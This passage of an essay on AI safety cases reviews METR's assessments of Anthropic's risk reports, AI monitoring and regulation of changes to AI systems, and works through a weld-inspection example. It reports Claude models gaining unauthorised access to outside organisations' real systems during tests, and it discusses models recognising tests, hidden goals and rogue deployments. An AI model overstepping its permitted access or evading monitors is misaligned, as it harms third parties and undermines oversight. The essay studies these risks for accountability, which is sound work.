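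METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them but could not tell how much. Even at face value, the survey measures employees' opinions rather than the model's ability, and its sample is small. If the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

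METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. It wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. A few weeks without incidents provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. By the formula for constant failure rates, four weeks without a failure rule out only rates above about three failures per four weeks. This period of public use is better evidence about the model's abilities, since many users were trying to find out what it could do.

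Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then reviewed the revised version. The second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The first review is also worth reading because a better explanation can remove an objection to the report without making the model any safer.

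Anthropic had the right to redact these reviews or veto their publication. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the new model's training differed from the old one's.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic now publishes broader risk reports that cover several kinds of catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

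In the section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Three more concern how likely and harmful different kinds of misalignment are, and two concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that the list of hazards is complete, which is the kind of side claim Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. The eighth covers deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic also acknowledges limitations, including that models might recognize tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may help to find mistakes but can hardly count as independent.

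Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the alignment training, which is meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

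In March the hidden passages had made little difference. This time, examples missing from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Relying on limited capabilities is a concern because this support weakens as models improve. In the 2025 pilot, METR accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks of more than tens of minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded only that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The two findings concern different things, but it has clearly become harder to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

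METR has been more critical of another part of Anthropic's reports, on AI that automates research and development. A model that does much of a company's research could speed up progress so much that people can't keep up with the risks. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

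### An incident that turned up along the way

An outside review can also be useful before the reviewer has read anything. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake.

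Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and the search found no further case of similar or worse severity.

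METR's request therefore led to the discovery of a fourth incident, which Anthropic itself found. The incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic identified it only seven months later. In March, METR had been somewhat reassured by the absence of major incidents in public use. The discovery does not contradict that statement, which covered only public use, but it does show that a lack of known incidents depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them.

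### Four companies, and cases before training

A review of one company's report can't show whether its competitors are doing better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined the AI agents that the companies use internally and the risk of a rogue deployment, in which such agents would operate outside the company's control. The assessment, which METR called a pilot, covered 16 February to 16 March. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company's redactions removed information important to METR's conclusions. Readers can give more weight to a report that includes such a statement, because they know roughly how much of the reasoning they can see.

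All of these assessments concern models that already existed. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover safety cases for training runs, which are to be written before the run begins. The guidelines provide for a written dissent, vetoes and access for auditors.

A safety case written before training can draw on results from earlier models, forecasts of what the new model will be able to do, and the security of the environment in which it will train, because there is no model to test yet. Forecasts are uncertain, but they are useful because they can be proved wrong. If a developer predicts that a model will fail at a certain kind of task and the model succeeds, it is clear that the developer's understanding was faulty. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and in March 2026 it complained that there were too few claims that a test could refute.

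The written dissent resembles the counter-case in Assurance 2.0 and takes little effort to produce. A veto is much stronger, but its value depends on whether its holder is secure enough to use it, because vetoing a training run would disappoint managers who have already reserved a lot of computing power.

### The dispute over method

Few people defend the present frontier cases as complete. The dispute is over what to do about their weaknesses.

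Advocates of safety cases, such as Buhl and colleagues, put the burden of proof on the developer because nobody knows enough about frontier models to list sufficient precautions. They also think even a weak case is useful, since it gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. METR's reviews support this. Without a written argument, nobody could have pointed out that Anthropic's claim about the limit of the model's abilities depended on a survey of 16 people.

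Safety engineers have objected that frontier developers adopt the term "safety case" more readily than the methods behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper, compares research on frontier safety cases with established practice in safety engineering and finds the research less rigorous. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made similar complaints when they found no system description or hazard log.

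Anthropic's reports do better on some of these points. They set out the routes to catastrophe, state the claims separately and list the conditions under which the case would no longer be valid. But an engineer reviewing the weld classifier would object to two faults. The top claim of the Opus 4.6 report, that the risk is "very low but not negligible", has no number or other test that could prove it false. METR also criticised the pilot for not making clear which evidence was critical, so a reader couldn't tell which result would have changed the conclusion.

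Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend on the system around the AI, so better wording would not satisfy them. For a frontier model, that system includes monitoring, limits on what the model may access, and people who check its work. METR made partly similar recommendations in March 2026. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and METR wanted this closer to 100%. METR also suggested deliberately testing the monitors and the human reviews. However, the October review relied more on the models' own limits than on the safeguards, the reverse of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

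Their advice is hard to follow completely, because no simple device can determine whether a thousand lines of new code contain a subtle flaw. Developers therefore use other models as monitors, but these may share the weaknesses of the model they check. METR recommended using several different models for important checks and having people verify the results.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a different objection, that it is too early to speak of verifying or auditing because the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should instead behave like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the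 discussion about standards, and anybody could judge whether the investigators were any good.

Cotra's objection applies well to the misalignment claims because researchers have no settled way to measure hidden goals. But written cases can still suggest hypotheses worth testing, and METR found several in the gaps in Anthropic's arguments. Developers also have to make release decisions before the science has matured, and a written case at least records their reasons.

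### Access, money and redactions

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company says it is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, since some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish but can still require redactions.

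The first results show that a reviewer can get better access without the public seeing more evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

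| METR's assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Full report, internal material, answers to questions, one interview | Review before publication | None |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | One minor issue reworded |
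| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| AI and research speed, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive private data | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

The reviewers with the best access so far therefore produced the report that outsiders are least able to check. The old arrangement was no better, because a reviewer who sees only the company's own report can miss whatever the company left out. But Cotra's aim of letting readers form their own view becomes harder to achieve as the evidence becomes more sensitive.

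Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit that accepts donations, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The company being evaluated still chooses its evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

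SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work if they applied to it.

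The point about authority is right, because a bank supervisor acts under a law that the bank cannot cancel, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. The evidence of bias is weaker. METR has said publicly that one report did not support its own conclusion and that another was far from adequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But each time METR has reviewed the misalignment sections, it has agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if a reviewer concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

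### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

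A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

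Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles what Anthropic and METR do voluntarily, except that the law does not require an outsider to read the redacted parts and judge whether they matter.

SB 53 does not require an assurance case or an independent audit either. A developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their risks. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also commit to independent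 outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

Unlike a British offshore operator, a developer covered by SB 53 does not need an official to accept its safety argument before the model goes into use.

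## Keeping the case valid when the system changes

An assessor accepts a case for a system as it was at the time of the review. In the welding company's draft argument, Claim 6 was that the claims about the classifier, the inspectors and the workflow stay true for as long as the classifier is in use, but the draft had only a placeholder where the support for Claim 6 should be. To support it, the company has to know what could make those claims false, how it would find out, and what it would do then.

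### What makes an accepted case false

A system can change a good deal without being retrained. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a personnel department that uses vendor-provided settings to adjust the scoring weights in a recruitment system and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. These adjustments may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The welding company could do the same by moving its classifier's threshold, and a company that uses a language model could do it by rewording the model's standing instructions.

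A change to one system can also invalidate the case for another. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets tighter alarm limits for those rated high-risk by the first. The first vendor updates its model using a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may now perform worse, although it has not changed, because the scores it receives no longer mean quite the same thing.

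The case needs to be reviewed again for each new use, even if the task seems identical. ONR expects some experience to carry over from one application to the next, but less if people will depend more heavily on the AI in the new one.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or the equipment that nobody decides to make. For example, a scanner's lamp dims, or a supplier alters its film slightly. Inspectors' behavior can drift too. The company's trial measured how often they dismissed correct flags when the classifier was fairly new to them, and that rate could change after two years of false alarms.

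Some of these failures are hard to notice. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) distinguishes failures that an ordinary monitor or a person would catch quickly from plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they start to affect other parts of the plant. If a failure affects safety, the report rates it one step riskier when the output is plausible but wrong. An unflagged crack is this kind of failure, because the film looks like thousands of others.

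### A new X-ray source

Suppose the company replaces its X-ray source with one that runs at a higher voltage. Exposures are shorter, but the rays pass through steel more easily, so a thin crack looks fainter on the film.

The company first logs what it replaced, when, why, and who approved the change. It should do this before it X-rays any production welds with the new source.

It then follows the links from the source to the claims that depend on it, and finds a weakness in its own case. The operating conditions specify the type of scanner and require films to pass an image-quality check, but they don't cover the X-ray source. The new films pass the check, so the listed conditions are still met. The source is linked to the dependent claims through the assumption that the X-ray equipment is properly calibrated, and through the side claim that the test films represent the films in use. A company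 without such links, like many in the Norwegian interviews, would probably read the list of conditions and carry on.

| Part of the case | After the change | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The pipework can tolerate 3 missed defects in 100 | Stands | Nothing, because the pipes are the same |
| The X-ray equipment is calibrated | Falls | Has the new source calibrated |
| The list of ways a defect can get through | Stands after a review | Asks the hazard team about new ones, such as underexposed films |
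| Claim 3.1: the classifier met its limit on the test films | Stands | Nothing, because it is a true statement about an old test |
| The test films represent the films in use | Falls | Makes test films with the new source |
| Claim 3: the classifier misses at most 1 defect in 100 | Loses its support | Repeats the test |
| Claim 4: inspectors dismiss at most 2 correct flags in 100 | Loses its support | Repeats the trial, since fainter marks are easier to dismiss |
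| Claim 5: the workflow loses nothing | Stands after a check | Confirms that the film numbers are still readable |
| Claims 1 and 2: inspection as a whole is good enough | Lose their support | Waits for claims 3 and 4 |

Claim 3 may still be true, but the company no longer has good evidence for it.

ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate way of judging whether a change affects the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. Here the company can skip the strength calculation and most of the software tests, but the classifier test is harder to repeat. Suppose the company can X-ray only 200 of the old test's 473 defects again, because the others came from repair records and welders ground them out years ago. If the classifier finds all 200, that supports a miss rate of at most 1.5 in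 100. Adding the inspectors' allowance would bring the total to about 3.5 in 100, over the limit of 3. The company therefore has to find or make 99 more defects before it starts the test, and the classifier has to detect all 299.

Until then, the company can treat films from the new source as outside the operating conditions and give them to two inspectors who work without the classifier. After the tests, it adds the X-ray source to the operating conditions and issues a new version of the case. It keeps the old version, which still applies to the welds it inspected with the old source. It may also want extra ultrasonic checks for the first few months. ONR suggests starting with stricter controls where a component's reliability is uncertain and relaxing them as experience grows, which works only if the designers allowed for this.

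The assessor should come back for this change, because the operating conditions are different and both of the main claims rest on new evidence. Replacing a broken screen with an identical one needs only a log entry. It's best to agree with the assessor beforehand on which changes require them to come back, since a company that has just paid for an X-ray source will be tempted to call the change minor.

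### Safety performance indicators

The procedure above starts when somebody reports a change. Drift can go unreported, so the company needs a measurement that detects it automatically. A safety performance indicator is a measurable threshold tied to a claim, chosen so that crossing it shows the claim is false. UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on such indicators.

Claim 5 has a simple one. If the company X-rays 2,000 welds in a month and records only 1,999 decisions, the workflow has lost a film and the claim is false.

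Claim 3 is much harder to monitor because defects are rare. Suppose 1 weld in 1,000 is defective, which gives two defects a month, and the classifier's miss rate rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. It will then miss one defect every ten months on average. The company checks 10% of accepted welds with ultrasound, so if inspectors find none of the missed defects, these checks will find one about every 100 months. The chance that they find nothing in the first two years is 79% (e^(−0.24) ≈ 0.79). By then, two or three defective welds will probably have gone into the plant. Even if the company checked every weld with ultrasound, it would take ten months on average to find the first missed defect.

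A faster indicator needs more defects. The company could keep 100 pieces of pipe with known defects and X-ray them every month, with a threshold of four misses. If the pieces are a fair sample of real defects, a classifier that misses 1 in 100 has less than a 2% chance of reaching the threshold in a given month, and one that misses 5 in 100 has a 74% chance. This adds 5% to the number of exposures. The company has to take new films each time, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer for the same file, and rerunning old files would never reveal a worn scanner. The company learns little more about the true miss rate by using the same pieces every month, but the results do show when something has changed.

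The number of flags is easier to monitor. At 5 flags per 100 sound welds, the company expects about 100 a month, and chance alone will rarely move that by more than 30. If fainter films cut the number to 60, the company will see the drop within a month. The drop doesn't show that the classifier is missing more defects, so the flag count belongs with the side claim that the test films represent the films in use.

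With statistical indicators like these, crossing the threshold is strong evidence against the claim, though not quite proof. Staying within it is much weaker evidence for the claim. A classifier five times worse than allowed would usually still go two years without a missed defect in the ultrasonic checks, a result that would look reassuring in a report to managers.

### Who has to approve a change

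#### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make the planned modifications without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

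If the weld classifier were a medical device, its plan might allow retraining on new films from the same equipment, provided the new version passed a test on 299 fresh defects. The plan would not cover a new X-ray source unless it explicitly included one.

#### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The European Union's July 2026 amendment did not change the definition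 or the reassessment rule.

An exception covers systems that keep learning in use, if the provider set out the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. A model that stays fixed between twice-yearly retrainings doesn't clearly qualify. But the definition itself excludes foreseen or planned changes, so a retraining plan in the original assessment may have much the same effect as an FDA plan. CERRE, whose series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, says official guidance should clarify cases such as routine retraining. It also notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

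If someone other than the original provider makes the modification, they become the new provider. Under the July amendment, the original provider will have to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. These duties apply alongside the rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The forklift camera unit instead comes under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own similar definition.

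#### Feedback under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, so no authority approves changes under it. A builder following it should collect data from operation, compare them with the indicators, investigate surprises and correct the safety case as well as the product.

| | FDA plan | EU AI Act | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI-enabled medical devices | High-risk AI | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles |
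| Settled in advance | Planned changes and how to test them | Changes the first assessment foresaw | Indicators and how to respond to them |
| An unplanned change | May need a new submission | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or purpose | The builder traces the effects and corrects the case |
| Drift | Outside the plan | Left to a separate monitoring plan | The indicators should reveal it |

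Under the first two arrangements, a builder gains by foreseeing as many changes as possible. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A plan that permitted "any retraining that improves accuracy" would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also approve changes that nobody had examined. Approval in advance also covers only one product at a time. In the hospital example, the first vendor's update was part of a declared plan and would probably not count as a substantial modification, yet it could still disrupt the ward's alarms.

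Neither arrangement helps much with drift, because drift happens without anyone making a change at a particular time. The AI Act addresses it by requiring providers to write a monitoring plan, but the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The welding company would do best to combine the approaches by agreeing a list of changes with the assessor beforehand and using indicators for everything else.

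### Cases that update themselves

A program that already holds the claims, links and indicators could update the case as data arrive. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* because retraining, new data and new tools keep making old evidence obsolete. They would connect the claims to live measurements. One software tool would import risk assessments and test results and revise the case after every round of design or testing. Another would help government bodies or accredited third parties check that the evidence is authentic and the safeguards still work. A registry would store the approved versions so that overseers could trace changes.

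Most of this is still at the design stage. Lee and colleagues apply their framework to an AI system that evaluates government tenders, which is a real setting but very different from a machine that can injure somebody. This application doesn't show whether automatic updating catches unsafe changes sooner than people would. Nuclear plants can't provide much of a test yet either, since ONR knows of few AI systems in operation there, particularly in safety-related roles.

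Updating a safety case automatically is also objectionable in principle, because a safety case is supposed to record that particular people examined the evidence and accepted the remaining doubts for stated reasons. If software replaces last month's test report with this month's and still shows the claim as supported, nobody has made that judgement. The software also repeats every mistake in its measurements. Before the welding company's pilot, it would have reported an excellent miss rate every month, because the test labels left out the angled cracks.

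I would not give up on automation for this reason, but the objection does suggest where to stop.

Software is good at detecting that a certificate has expired, that the installed weights don't match the tested ones, or that an indicator has crossed its threshold. It can then safely withdraw support from a claim, because a mistaken withdrawal causes only some delay and a few extra inspections. A named person should have to restore support and write down why, because a mistaken restoration can put a cracked pipe into service.

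Even this arrangement can make staff careless if there are too many false alarms. If a case has 20 independent indicators and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one false alarm will occur in about one month in three. Staff who have restored the same claim five times will probably restore it a sixth time without checking, so the company should use few indicators and investigate every alarm.
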